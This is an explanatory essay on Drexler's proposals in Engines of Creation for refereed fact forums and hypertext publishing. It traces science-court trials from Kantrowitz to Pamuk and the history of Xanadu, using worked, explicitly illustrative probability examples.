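# Fact forums and hypertext in Drexler's Engines of Creation

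## What is a fact forum, and why did Drexler want one?

*Engines of Creation* is a 1986 book by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler that did much to popularize the word "nanotechnology". Most of it is about machines, including molecular assemblers, programmable devices that would build almost any stable structure by bonding molecules together one after another, and artificial intelligence that would do engineering far faster than people can. Two chapters near the end are about institutions. Chapter 13 proposes the fact forum, a public, refereed procedure in which opposing experts work out which technical facts they agree on, which they dispute and which nobody knows, without recommending any policy. Chapter 14 proposes hypertext publishing, in which links connect a text to criticism of it.

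Drexler took the idea of a fact forum from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who published it in 1967. Journalists called it a "science court", though Jurs (2010) points out in *Science Court* that Kantrowitz had not suggested that name. Drexler uses it only for government-run forums.

### Why foresight had to speed up

Drexler's case for a new procedure starts with two technologies he expected within decades, assemblers able to copy themselves and AI systems able to out-think whole societies. He thought either could kill people on a vast scale through accident or abuse. He considers several ways of stopping them and rejects each one. Researchers who abstain leave the work to others. A country that bans the research gives the lead to a rival, perhaps a worse one. A treaty could not draw a clear line between allowed and banned research, because biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small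 steps, as ordinary computing does to AI. Inspectors also couldn't be sure of finding a hidden laboratory whose products are microscopic or consist of software. Enforcing a ban by arms would mean conquering states that have nuclear weapons. He leaves room for selective delay, but argues that if technology won't slow down much, people have to foresee its consequences faster.

Drexler's preferred defence was the "active shield", an automated system that protects against attack and cannot itself attack anyone. Foresight here means judging beforehand whether such a system would work. He expected disputes over how safe a given replicator is, whether a shield will be secure, whether doctors could reverse a procedure for preserving the body, and whether people can trust a particular AI system. He compared these with the disputes of his own day over low-level radiation, reactor meltdowns, acid rain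 and missile defence, and expected society to handle the new ones just as badly.

Drexler later took back some of this. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition, Drexler (2006) wrote that there was no need to build tiny self-replicating machines, since desktop-sized factories would be simpler and more efficient. That removes the most lurid item on the list but does little to weaken the case for fact forums, which requires only that technical choices be important and come quickly. The claim that nobody can stop the technology also matters less than its place in the argument suggests, because a government that could ban a dangerous device would still have to find out which devices are dangerous.

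### From medieval trials to due process

Drexler thinks voters should not judge technical facts. He accepts the slogan "The people must control technology" if it means that technology should serve human needs, but he thinks it is hopeless to expect the electorate to settle questions of engineering. He notes that the public agrees with him, citing a US National Science Foundation survey in which 85 percent of American adults said that most citizens lack the knowledge to choose which technologies to develop.

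So the job falls to experts, who do it badly in two ways. Sometimes a government or a company appoints a committee, which meets in private and expects people to trust its conclusions because of its members' reputations. Those who appoint it often have reasons to prefer one answer. In Drexler's example, a drug regulator takes more blame for one death from a new drug than for a thousand deaths that an unavailable drug would have prevented. At other times the experts fight in public. Each camp recruits its own Nobel laureates, reporters with no technical training pass on both versions, and listeners resort to asking who pays the speaker. Cautious scientists drop out or start shouting too.

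Confusion about facts can also cause political conflict. Two neighbours may dislike encephalitis and pesticide poisoning equally but still quarrel over spraying for mosquitoes, because one believes the local mosquitoes often carry the disease and the other believes the pesticide is highly toxic. If neither notices that they disagree about facts, each will suspect the other's motives.

Drexler compares today's ways of settling factual disputes with medieval justice. Trial by battle gave the case to whoever won the fight; today opponents attack each other in the press until one side's position is no longer politically viable. Under compurgation, an accused man went free if enough neighbours swore to his honesty; now experts swear to a fact until the list of names looks long enough. In the Star Chamber, which the English abolished in 1641, the king's councillors judged people in secret. Drexler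 sees its modern counterpart in closed expert committees, such as those of the National Academy of Sciences. Only trial by ordeal has no real modern equivalent, though he suspects that a quiet scientist caught in a media fight would see a resemblance.

The comparison is a little unfair, because experts who sign a statement have usually studied the question, and a reader can look up their reasons, which nobody could do with a neighbour's oath. But a signed statement doesn't oblige anyone to answer the other side, and Drexler wants to fix that defect.

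Societies replaced these methods with due process for judging people. Drexler uses the term for a few rules taken from court procedure. Allegations must be specific. Both sides must have the chance to speak, confront and rebut each other, and cross-examine. The public must be able to watch. Both sides must accept the jury as impartial, and a judge must keep order and enforce the rules.

Drexler finds that scientific journals follow the same rules as courts, but more slowly and loosely. A good journal demands specific statements and is open, in theory, to every side of a controversy. Opponents confront each other through letters and articles. Peer reviewers weigh the evidence as jurors do, editors enforce the rules as judges do, and publication keeps the dispute public. Drexler concludes that courts and journals both work tolerably well because of the rules they share.

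This is the shakiest step in the chapter. Courts and journals are a small sample, and they settle disputes differently. A dispute in chemistry often ends because somebody runs a new experiment, which courts can't rely on in the same way, and cross-examination would not have ended it sooner. Drexler appeals to experience for the value of due process and gives no error rates. It is easier to accept his more modest claim that due process is the best approach anyone has found, and that society will do better by trying it than by not trying.

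Drexler could find no existing institution that was quick, open to the public and aimed at the facts on which policy depends. Courts, he says, are unsuited to technical questions. Journals are better, but they developed around the speed of print and post and the needs of academic science. They favour questions of scientific interest over questions that a legislator has to answer, and they tend to treat engineering claims as news that needs no review. A review article may cover several sides of a controversy, but from one author's point of view. Conferences move faster, though good manners and tight schedules keep the debate shallow. The informal networks in which scientists argue things out by telephone are private.

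### How a forum would run

A fact forum begins with a dispute. A sponsoring group sets up a committee, which works like a journal's editorial board and nominates a referee and a technical panel. Each side has an expert advocate who assembles and presents its strongest case.

The advocates start by listing what they see as the key facts in order of importance, and discussion begins with the statement at the top of each list. The ranking keeps the hearing from focusing on the other side's most embarrassing small mistake, because an advocate who puts a trivial point first wastes the top place on the list. Listing facts also breaks a broad dispute into checkable claims, such as a figure for the yearly chance of a meltdown in a given type of reactor instead of "Nuclear power is unsafe."

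Drexler separates facts from values with a test borrowed from the philosopher Karl Popper, which counts a statement as factual, whether true or false, if some experiment or observation could in principle disprove it. Kantrowitz had given an example in an interview with Drexler for *Space Settlement* (1977), a special issue of L-5 News, which was published by a society that promoted space colonies. The hearing would consider what a ten-gigawatt solar power station in orbit would cost, which is a question of fact, but not whether building one is a good idea. An engineer who quoted a price per kilowatt-hour would have to show the calculation behind it and the extrapolations used in that calculation.

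Rounds of argument, cross-examination and negotiation follow. The referee enforces the rules and also looks for statements that both sides will accept, which trial judges mostly don't do. An advocate who began by calling a chemical harmless might settle for the statement that studies of a certain size have found no effect. Drexler doesn't separate these stages, whereas Kantrowitz put mediation first and used cross-examination only where mediation failed.

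Where disagreement remains, the panel writes opinions that set out what seems known and what is still uncertain. Panelists may say that nobody knows, or that the evidence gives only a rough idea, and Drexler expects them to do so readily because it protects their reputations. New evidence can reopen any question. The forum publishes the background arguments, the agreed statements and the panel's opinions together. Drexler compares the result to a set of journal articles that ends with a concise review article. The review makes no recommendations, but the experts can still make them through other channels.

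A fact forum differs from a journal mainly in purpose and pace. It covers one issue rather than a whole field, and it summarises knowledge for people making a decision, whereas a journal supplies scientists with new data. It moves as fast as mail, meetings and electronic messages allow, and hypertext could carry the same exchanges.

### Who sits on the panel

The panel is the forum's jury, but Drexler wants it to consist of people who understand the subject. Courts draw jurors from the whole population because courts can punish people, and a jury of ordinary citizens ties the power of the police to the standards of the community. A fact forum doesn't punish anyone or make policy, and Drexler thinks the public has enough control over it because people can watch it and decide whether to believe the results. He also thinks an incompetent panel would do as much harm as a biased one.

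The sponsor has to look for panelists in related fields, because experts who are already part of the dispute would either bias the panel or split it. Drexler believes this is practical because technical judgment rests largely on experiments and calculations, and anyone with a firm grasp of the fundamentals can follow what the specialists say. Both sides must consent to the selection, and advocates can reject panelists who seem biased, much as lawyers challenge jurors. Kantrowitz told L-5 News that traces of bias might survive this screening, but that it would still improve on a system without it.

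How well an outsider can judge probably depends on the dispute. A statistician from another field can check a count of cancer cases. But where competence takes years of working with one kind of instrument, an outsider may end up taking a specialist's word, which the procedure was supposed to avoid. A side that expects to lose can also withhold consent by rejecting every name proposed. Drexler answers that refusal will look bad, and that opponents who each believe they are right tend to welcome impartial arbitration, a point he takes from the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. This answer applies much less well to a company that profits from every year of delay than to sincere opponents.

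Drexler calls the court only "a source for ideas", and the analogy is weak in several places. A criminal trial must reach a verdict on what one person did on one occasion, while a forum examines what causes what, and next year's experiment may answer that better than any witness could. Jurors learn something from watching a witness speak, but Drexler says in his notes that the manner of speaking counts for little in science, so a forum could work entirely in writing. Trials also have two sides, while a debate over energy has at least four, since gas, coal, nuclear and solar power all have defenders. Drexler replies that such debates can be divided into questions about numbers, and a number can only be larger or smaller than someone claims. This works for costs and risks, but it is less convincing when experts disagree about which model should produce the number.

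### Why many sponsors

Drexler would support any government step towards due process, even one as small as consulting both sides before appointing a committee. But he did not want a central "Science Court Agency". He thought it might work well and do no visible harm, yet could still do serious hidden harm, because without competitors nobody would try out a better procedure. He preferred to let universities and other groups run forums in their own ways, so that the best methods could spread. A forum needs no legal powers for this. Its findings only have to be more credible than the word of any single person, committee, company or interest group.

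Having many sponsors also guards against abuse. A group that rigs its forums will get a bad reputation, and no group can bury an important fact if others are free to hold hearings on it. Drexler calls this reliability through redundancy, the principle that lets a bridge with spare cables survive when one snaps. In his chapter on dangerous technologies, he adds that the spare parts must be truly independent. Forums that drew on the same few panelists or the same source of money would not meet that condition.

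If two forums disagree, people need a way to decide which to believe. Drexler wants public debate to judge the procedures for finding facts and leave most of the facts themselves to those procedures. His whole design depends on people being able to do this. Someone who has no idea whether a dose of radiation is harmful must still be able to tell whether both sides had a fair chance to answer. That seems plausible for gross abuses, such as a hearing with only one side present, but much less plausible when a panel has been subtly chosen to favor one side.

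### Five leukemia cases

Drexler mentions a dispute from the 1980s over whether five cases of leukemia within three miles of a waste dump showed a deadly hazard or were only due to chance. This makes a good test case, but he gives no further figures, so the numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose national rates predict two cases among the people living inside the circle. If cases occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly *k* cases is e⁻² × 2ᵏ / *k*!. The probabilities of zero through four cases are 0.135, 0.271, 0.271, 0.180 and 0.090, which add up to about 0.947. Five or more cases therefore occur near a harmless dump about 5 percent of the time.

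The residents' advocate will say that 5 percent is a small number, and the dump's advocate will say that there are many dumps. Among 100 harmless sites of this kind, about five will show five or more cases by chance, and those are the sites that reach the newspapers. Five cases are therefore surprising if an inspector found a leak and then counted them, but much less surprising if the cases are the reason anyone looked, since some site was almost certain to have that many.

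A panel could also estimate how likely it is that a site with a cluster is leaking. Suppose that 5 of the 100 sites leak, and that a leak doubles the risk nearby, to four expected cases. Five or more cases would then occur near a leaking site about 37 percent of the time, so about two of the leaking sites would show a cluster, along with about five of the 95 harmless ones. A site with a cluster would have a little more than a one-in-four chance of leaking, which is far from proof but well above the 5 percent chance one would have assumed without the case count.

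The statements that come out of such a hearing might sort like this:

| Statement | Where the forum leaves it |
|---|---|
| Five people living within three miles developed leukemia in the period. | Agreed |
| National rates predict about two cases. | Agreed |
| Chance alone produces five or more cases at about one such site in twenty. | Agreed |
| Three miles is the right distance, although groundwater does not spread in a circle. | Disputed; the panel gives an opinion |
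| Investigators chose the site before they knew the number of cases. | Disputed; the panel gives an opinion |
| Chemicals from the dump reached the five patients. | Unknown until someone tests the wells |
| The dump caused at least one of the five cases. | Unknown |

The table doesn't cover whether to move the families out. Given a one-in-four chance of a leak, one town council might pay to move them, while another might test the wells first.

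## What happened when science courts were tried?

Kantrowitz turned to due process after losing an argument over how the United States should send people to the Moon. He wanted NASA to launch several smaller rockets and join their cargo together in low orbit. As Drexler tells it in *Finding the Facts*, chapter 13 of *Engines of Creation*, an expert committee backed the plan, it would have saved billions of dollars, and nobody answered Kantrowitz's arguments. NASA built giant rockets anyway, and the report ended up in a White House safe. Drexler gives only Kantrowitz's side, not NASA's reply, even though the chapter is about hearing both sides.

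In a 1967 article in *Science*, summarised by Jurs, Kantrowitz made three demands: separate the scientific part of a decision from the moral and political part, keep judges apart from advocates, and publish the results. Few people noticed. In 1975 he added cross-examination. By then the sociologist Allan Mazur had proposed much the same procedure without having heard of Kantrowitz. Mazur recalls in *The Science Court* (1993) that the physicist Hans Bethe put the two in touch. Bethe had his own reason to want a better procedure. According to Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, he had defended the safety of nuclear power at a congressional hearing with the backing of eight Nobel laureates, and his opponent also had eight.

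In 1976 Kantrowitz chaired a task force on science courts for President Ford's administration. That May, in Physics Today's *Funds per physicist drop at PhD-granting universities*, he said the first case had to be one "where both sides genuinely seek an opportunity to be heard". *Science* printed the task force's interim report that summer, without peer review. Mazur, who drafted it with Kantrowitz, thought the report's most important new step was to have the advocates list the facts they agreed on before they argued about the rest.

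About 250 people came to discuss the report at Leesburg, Virginia, in September. The best-known critic there was the anthropologist Margaret Mead. Drexler writes that the organisers invited her to speak against the idea and she spoke for it. Mazur, who ate lunch with her and Kantrowitz, watched them charm each other until she endorsed a trial. Drexler also writes that a committee representing 28 scientific societies endorsed the idea, while Mazur writes that the societies' leaders endorsed the experiment. The difference matters because a person can want to test something without expecting it to work. Mazur himself strongly favoured a test but was agnostic about a permanent court.

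Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977, within days of that endorsement. Mazur says Carter's White House had other priorities, though it wasn't hostile, and plans for a national experiment faded. Kantrowitz later attributed this to politicians' reluctance to create an institution they might not be able to control.

### Three attempts in 1977

A review of fusion power that spring came closest to a full-scale test. Drexler credits it to the Department of Energy, though Jurs attributes it to the department's predecessor. Officials had to assess eleven alternative reactor concepts and thought ordinary peer review would take too long. Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects* (1978) describes the procedure. Each concept had advocates, usually people who had helped develop it, and critics who looked for weak points in its physics and engineering. A panel of plasma physicists,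 reactor specialists and a utility industry representative then scored each concept on how far they trusted its physics, how likely engineers were to develop the technology, and how desirable the finished reactor would be.

James Decker, who chaired the steering committee, was generally pleased. Some critics had misunderstood or neglected their role, but others accepted the advocates' position when the evidence convinced them, whereas a lawyer could not abandon a client's case in that way. He thought examining individual issues was more valuable than the total scores.

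Drexler reports that the department found the procedure efficient and useful, but he doesn't mention how much it differed from a fact forum. The panel included plasma physicists, although he wanted panelists from neighbouring fields. Scoring a reactor's desirability also mixes facts with preferences.

The second attempt, in Minnesota, failed. Two electric cooperatives planned a 172-mile high-voltage line across the west of the state. Federal agencies wouldn't let it follow the interstate highways, where they thought it would be unsightly, and state agencies kept it out of wildlife areas. The proposed route therefore cut diagonally across farmers' fields. In March 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on the line's effects on health and safety. Officials at the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to fund it.

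The utilities accepted that scope. The farmers wanted the court to consider whether the state needed the line, where else it could run, how it would affect farming, and the use of eminent domain, the power to take private land for a public purpose. They also wanted the governor, rather than a panel of scientists, to act as judge. Perpich rejected both requests in the spring of 1978, and the court never met. Jurs calls this the highest-profile attempt of the period and writes that many people saw it as a failure of the concept. Drexler's chapter lists several signs of progress but doesn't mention this attempt.

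The third case never reached a hearing. John Bailar, editor-in-chief of the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, wanted guidelines on routine X-ray screening for breast cancer, and in early 1977 he proposed a science court on it. By his account, the possibility alone made the medical societies agree on guidelines. Drexler concludes that "the mere threat of due process is already saving lives."

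That goes well beyond the evidence. Bailar was a party to the dispute, and his report shows only that the societies changed their position. Whether less screening saved lives depends on how many cancers the X-rays caused and how many they caught early enough to treat, which is the sort of question a forum would have examined. A threat can also work on people who are right but would rather avoid a public fight.

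### Syracuse, Berkeley and Dartmouth

Mazur, at Syracuse University, tested only the referee's part of the procedure. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, two scientists at a veterans' hospital, had warned that the electromagnetic fields of power lines could harm people. Four other experts considered the fields harmless. The two sides had testified at the same hearings for three years without comparing their positions point by point. Mazur wrote to all six and passed their claims and criticisms back and forth.

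*Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker 1981) reproduces the three claims Becker and Marino began with. They said that such fields can cause biological effects in people, that fields from high-voltage lines probably do, and that nobody can show these effects to be harmless. Their opponents objected that the claims were untestable, because refuting the first would require ruling out every conceivable biological effect, the second gave no threshold for "probably", and refuting the third would require proof that no hazard existed.

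The revised list was much better. It predicted that people exposed to a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would be more likely than a control group to differ in growth, stress, behaviour, and the working of the heart and nervous system. It also gave examples of what to measure for each. Two of the opposing experts found the list specific enough to disagree with. A third still thought it almost impossible to judge, partly because Becker and Marino could always propose another measurement if the first ones showed nothing. The fourth did not comment.

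Another weakness was that the list named 18 measurements without settling how many differences would count. If researchers tested each measurement separately at the usual 5 percent level, and the results were independent, a harmless line would still appear to have at least one effect about 60 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60). A referee would have needed at least one more round to settle the number.

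The exchange did clear up one misunderstanding. Becker and Marino had believed that one opponent thought biological effects were impossible, but he told Mazur he did not think so. Mazur later concluded from this and other trials that experts who finally compare positions disagree less than they or anyone else had supposed.

Kantrowitz ran the first complete hearing at Berkeley in 1983. The geneticist Beverly Paigen and the biochemist William Havender had clashed publicly over birth defects and genetic damage near Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State. They met privately over several weeks to work out where they differed, then cross-examined each other in public before a panel of graduate students. Paigen, Havender and the panel agreed on eleven statements of fact. They also listed the disputed points on which new evidence might change their minds, which a health agency could have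 used to decide what to study next. Using students made this a weak test of the panel, since Drexler wanted panelists experienced enough to judge specialists.

On 24 May 1985 Kantrowitz held a hearing at Dartmouth College on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme for shooting down nuclear missiles. Mandel (1986), in *Star Wars*, names two participants: Edward Gerry, who belonged to a team advising Reagan on the technology, and Richard Garwin, a physicist who opposed the programme. Reason puts the number of scientists at four. Gerry and Garwin spent the morning agreeing, so they had almost nothing left to debate in the public session that afternoon. Kantrowitz found this embarrassing.

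They agreed on fifteen statements. Three were that a workable defence must keep enemy space mines out of lethal range of its satellites, that countermeasures were a fundamental problem for a high-performance defence, and that the programme was exploring possible solutions to every countermeasure raised in public. Mandel calls these "hardly breakthrough propositions", which seems fair, though the first does set a condition that engineers could check a design against. The third only describes the programme's work, so a supporter and an opponent could both sign it while expecting opposite results.

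The number of agreed statements is a poor measure of success, because two advocates can share a mistake or weaken a sentence until neither objects to it. None of the trials included a later check on whether the agreed statements were true, or a comparison with what an ordinary committee would have written. No one showed that a hearing changed a policy. The fusion review was meant to help officials choose which concepts to fund, but without a comparison nobody can tell whether it improved their choices. Mazur said that audiences seemed to find the university hearings educational, and in 1993 he recommended keeping the procedure in universities and not promoting it further for the time being.

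### Whose questions get a hearing?

Critics had said from the start that nobody could separate the facts in a policy dispute from the values. Mazur thought the trials had shown that people could. He didn't claim that factual statements could be free of all values, only of the blatant kind that lead supporters and opponents to report different facts. For example, people can ask whether chemicals from Love Canal made the neighbours ill without deciding who should move or who should pay.

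The proposed court in Minnesota had a different problem, because the protesting farmers thought it would deal only with side issues. The physicist Barry Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone interviewed the farmers and concluded that health was not their main concern. According to Physics Today's summary of Casper and Wellstone's article, health got so much attention partly because environmental impact statements gave protesters a place to raise it, and partly because uncertain dangers help to organise a movement. The farmers were angry about having to give up land without their consent, for a public need they doubted.

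Ronnie Brooks, an assistant to the governor, disagreed and said that health and safety were by far the main issues voiced. Neither account is neutral, since Brooks worked for the man who had proposed the court, and Casper was so moved by the farmers' case that he ran for lieutenant governor on it. But both accounts can be true, because people will voice the complaints officials are prepared to hear. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy* also describes a dispute about land use and energy needs.

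Kantrowitz replied that a court could take up the farmers' wider issues as long as it kept to their factual basis. That would have helped, since the region's need for more electricity depended partly on future demand, and engineers can estimate the costs of alternative routes. Drexler's procedure goes further by letting each side rank the key facts for itself. In Minnesota the governor chose the question, whereas under Drexler's procedure the farmers could have put the demand forecast first.

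Neither Drexler's procedure nor Kantrowitz's could have taken up the complaint about consent. Drexler uses Popper's test of whether an observation could disprove a statement, while Kantrowitz (1995), in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, uses Popper's point that no policy follows from facts alone. On either view, "they should not take our land without asking" is not a matter for the forum. That may be the right way to run a fact forum, but it also lets a government offer one on health and leave the larger grievance untouched. Mazur's trials don't answer this objection, because they began after somebody had picked the topic.

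The broader doubt about whether facts can be separated from values persisted after the trials. Kantrowitz notes that Vice President Al Gore's 1993 report on reforming government dismissed the science court largely for this reason and recommended scientific advisory boards. Kantrowitz suspected that Gore did not want facts and values separated. Kantrowitz himself believed that people can separate them better if they try, and the revised list at Syracuse supports that limited claim.

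### Does a forum need a panel?

Other critics worried about the power of the judges. The biologist Barry Commoner saw the plan as an attempt to bring authoritarianism back into science. Garfield (1989), in *Can a Science Court Settle Controversies Between Scientists?*, reprints an earlier essay that describes a dilemma. If people defer to the court, its findings may distort the later political debate. Otherwise, the court is one more advisory panel, and the losers will keep arguing.

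Drexler answers that panelists can admit ignorance and reopen a question when evidence arrives, and that rival sponsors would keep any one forum from becoming too powerful. Mazur went further and decided that the panel was unnecessary. In his trials, the few claims still in dispute at the end were always impossible to settle with the existing data, so judges would only have reported that the answer was unknown. He would have kept the referee, dropped the judges and published separate lists of agreed and disputed facts.

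Weisberg's *Scientists in SDI Debate Look for Middle Ground* describes a meeting in Santa Fe that worked somewhat like this. Two physicists who disagreed about missile defence talked in public with a mediator, and one of them said he had suspected they were further apart. They also agreed that the programme's funding was too high, a conclusion about policy that Kantrowitz's rules would have excluded.

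Mazur's argument depends on advocates giving way when the evidence is against them. His trials involved a few academics in something like a seminar. Under his plan, a company's expert could move a sound calculation to the disputed list by refusing to accept it. A reader couldn't then tell it from a question that was really unresolved, whereas a panel could say that one side was wrong.

A panel can also say how uncertain something is. "Unknown" covers both a one-in-four chance that a dump is leaking and a one-in-a-thousand chance, and a town council would want to know which it faced. Decker liked the fusion scores because they forced the evaluators to make difficult judgments of this kind.

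### Why the winning side stays away

In every trial of the procedure that Mazur knew of, the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part and the winning side had to be prodded, whereas Drexler expected both sides to join a forum because each would expect to win. At Syracuse, the experts who defended the power lines commented on the lists but refused to debate. One feared that a hearing would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility. Another said that an untried court might "go wrong".

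These experts were confident about the facts, so Drexler's premise held, but his conclusion did not follow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a utility has a 90 percent chance of building its line if there is no hearing. Winning a hearing would raise that chance to 95 percent, and losing would cut it to 40 percent. If the utility is 80 percent sure of winning, its chance of building the line after a hearing is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84 percent, so it does better to stay away. Opponents who are also 80 percent sure of winning have a reason to attend, because they would expect a hearing to raise their chance of stopping the line from 10 percent to 49 percent.

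Drexler also thought that refusing to take part would look bad. It would only look bad to people who noticed and cared, and Mazur doesn't report that the power-line experts suffered any consequences for refusing. Refusal is mostly not a problem when the sponsor controls something the participants need. Kantrowitz said that the fusion review worked because the department could impose its procedure, which the governor of Minnesota could not do.

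The Minnesota case doesn't fit Mazur's pattern neatly. The utilities were willing to attend a hearing on health, while the farmers, who had failed to stop the line, held out for a broader one. A losing side will accept a hearing only if it thinks the hearing covers an issue it wants to win. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concludes from this case that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions while the controversy stays among scientists, but not once it has reached the public. This limit would exclude many of the disputes Drexler had in mind.

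### Pamuk's citizen jury

The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk revived the idea in her 2021 book *Politics and Expertise*, in a chapter called "A Proposal for a Science Court". In *Zeynep Pamuk's "Politics and Expertise"* (2022), she explains that she keeps Kantrowitz's opposing advocates because their questions expose the weaknesses of each view to the public. She rejects his panel of scientists as elitist and wants the court to consider facts and values together.

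In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), Pamuk gives the example of a choice between strict and looser Covid-19 lockdowns. Scientists for each policy would present their evidence and question one another. A jury of randomly selected citizens, who would bring their own political beliefs, would then choose one of the policies. The Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024) adds that the jury's advice would not be binding.

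This design would have suited the Minnesota farmers much better, since a jury could have weighed their lack of consent along with the evidence on health. But it doesn't separate the facts from the policy choice, which is what Drexler wanted most. If eight of twelve jurors choose the strict lockdown, an outsider can't tell whether they believed its supporters' estimate of the deaths it would prevent or just cared less about its drawbacks. A fact forum would publish the estimate and leave the choice to others. Issues in Science and Technology's *Judging the Science* also warns that many jurors would arrive with their minds partly made up and that legislators could ignore the verdict.

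Other revivals have also moved away from a panel that only finds facts. In 2010, Jurs proposed a federal court to decide lawsuits that depend on complex science. RNA News' *Debating science in a court setting may boost public trust* summarizes an essay by Arik Shams, Leana King and Joy Liu, who want science courts to take up policy questions and help restore public trust in scientists. They would model these courts on the US court system, and they cite a Wellcome Trust-funded citizens' jury on genome editing as a less traditional way to involve the public.

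## What was hypertext supposed to add, and did the web deliver it?

A fact forum needs a sponsor, a referee, a panel and rounds of argument for each dispute. Drexler accepted that forums would be rather slow and would cover only a fraction of the facts people need. He thought formal institutions use very little of a society's mental energy. In chapter 14 of *Engines of Creation*, he looked for a way to let everybody else criticise technical claims without waiting for a forum.

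Drexler's answer was hypertext, text joined by links that a reader can follow in many directions. Ted Nelson published the word in 1965 (Wolf 1995, *The Curse of Xanadu*). Nelson wasn't a programmer, but since 1960 he had been designing a system, which he later named Xanadu, to store and connect everything anyone wrote. Drexler knew the people building it and based his chapter on their design.

### The design Drexler described

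Xanadu's back end was a network of computers that stored documents and the links between them. Its front end was the reader's machine, which fetched documents and displayed them to suit the reader. Users could link any part of any document to any part of another. When an author revised a text, the back end would store only the changed passages, so it could keep every earlier version with little extra storage.

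Anyone could publish for a small storage fee, and the system would pay authors a royalty whenever somebody read their work. Drexler expected this to bring in "even greater heaps of utter garbage" along with the knowledge. He wanted readers, rather than a central committee, to sort it by setting their front ends to show only material from publishers they trusted or material recommended by people they respected. Anyone who compiled a good guide to a subject would also earn royalties.

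The two-way link matters most to Drexler's argument. A footnote leads from a criticism to the text it criticizes, but readers of that text can't follow it back. Citation indexes already solved part of this problem in 1986, but only research libraries had them, they covered few subjects, and they ran months late. In Xanadu, a reader could follow the link from either end.

*The Open Society and Its Media* (Miller, Tribble and colleagues, 1994), written by four of the developers, explains two further properties that links need to support criticism. A link must point to a particular passage, because people usually object to one point rather than a whole book. Critics must also be able to add a link without editing the target, since authors rarely let them rewrite their pages. Xanadu attached links to the words themselves, which it stored once and displayed wherever anyone quoted them. An objection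 to a sentence would therefore appear beside every quotation of it, even in documents older than the objection.

Drexler developed the argument in a paper, "Hypertext Publishing and the Evolution of Knowledge". According to Xanadu's own bibliography, he submitted it to the Hypertext '87 conference, and the journal *Social Intelligence* printed an edited version in 1991. In it, Drexler describes knowledge as evolving, as ideas vary, spread and either survive criticism or don't. According to Breeden's online summary, he required a publishing system to have two-way links, comments on single sentences, public access, a way to charge readers and pay royalties, and automatic filters that each user controls. Drexler had noticed that a printed reply to a bad idea could take a year to appear. He also hoped that linked criticism would help with disputes such as acid rain and nuclear winter, where chemists,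 physicists and economists mostly read different journals.

### When silence counts as evidence

Drexler argued that hypertext would make criticism easier to find. In print, a refutation of a bad idea is just another publication, and most people who encounter the idea never see the refutation. If a link attaches the refutation to the idea, readers find both together. Bad ideas then lose credit sooner, and authors can revise a text and mark the old version "retracted". Once readers can count on seeing objections where they exist, they can also learn from the absence of objections. Drexler thought this last benefit might be the most important, because people judging a complicated proposal fear flaws everywhere, even where there are none.

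To check the last step, suppose that half of all new ideas in a field are sound, and that a sound idea never draws a fatal objection. Let *d* be the probability that critics find and post the flaw in an unsound idea. Out of 200 ideas, all 100 sound ones escape fatal objections, and so do 100 × (1 − *d*) of the unsound ones. The probability that an idea without a fatal objection is sound is therefore 1 / (2 − *d*).

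Silence raises confidence from 50 percent to only about 53 percent if *d* is 0.1, but to about 91 percent if *d* is 0.9. The software helps here only by raising *d*, which depends mostly on how hard people look. Suppose each reader independently has a 1 percent chance of spotting the flaw and posting it. Ten readers then give a *d* of about 0.1, and it takes about 230 to reach 0.9. Silence would therefore be substantial evidence for a famous proposal but almost none for an obscure one. Real readers aren't independent, though, and 230 engineers with the same training may all miss the same flaw.

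Drexler limits his claim to "an established hypertext system", which amounts to assuming a high *d*. He says less about bad objections. Suppose *d* is 0.9, but half of the sound ideas also draw an objection that looks fatal to a layman. An idea with such an objection would still have a 36 percent chance of being sound. Miller and colleagues partly answer this, since a reader could follow the links to see whether anybody had refuted the objection. But the reader would still have to judge the exchange, a job Drexler had given to a technical panel because most people can't do it. He did say the two proposals belonged together, with forums condensing the wide-ranging debates on hypertext into a short statement of the key facts.

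### Four years at Autodesk

Xanadu never became a public library. Wolf tells its story as a tragedy of missed deadlines and despair. In his account, Drexler was an early and frequent guest and "friendly critic" at the house where the programmers worked. In April 1988 the software company Autodesk announced it would buy 80 percent of the business. Roger Gregory, who had kept the project alive through the lean years, promised a product within 18 months, and Autodesk's founder, John Walker, said Xanadu would begin to change the world by 1995.

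Mark Miller, another of the programmers, found Gregory's code clumsy. It ran slowly and couldn't keep track of versions. He and colleagues from the research centre Xerox PARC discarded it and started again. They wrote each prototype in one programming language, then translated it into another. *Project Xanadu* reports that one former programmer told Gwern compiling the result took about a week. Autodesk's share price collapsed early in 1992, and the company let Xanadu go that August. Nelson had been told "six months" every time he asked when the software would ship. Gregory maintains that his discarded code was within six months of shipping, and Miller says the same of the code that replaced it.

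The developers give a less bleak account. Miller writes that he rejoined in 1988 largely because he feared the dangers of nanotechnology and thought better public discussion was the only hope, which is almost exactly Drexler's argument. By 1994 he and his colleagues had a server with working but buggy links, versions, permissions and reputation-based filters. The program that readers would use was still rough, and the servers couldn't yet connect to one another.

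These accounts are compatible. The software seems to have been more real than Wolf's word "vaporware" suggests, but nobody used it to argue about anything important on a large scale. Xanadu's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether Drexler was right that linked criticism improves judgement, though it does count against his expectation that small systems would be useful almost at once and grow from there. Wolf reports that the architects gave vague answers when a newcomer asked them to describe a typical customer.

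### What the web kept and what it left out

Two of Drexler's forecasts held up well. He expected following a reference to take about a second, instead of the few hundred seconds it took in a good library, and a working web link takes about that long. He also expected the price to fall from several dollars an hour to a mass-market level within ten years. In 1996, ten years after the book was published, the online service AOL began selling American households unlimited access for about $20 a month.

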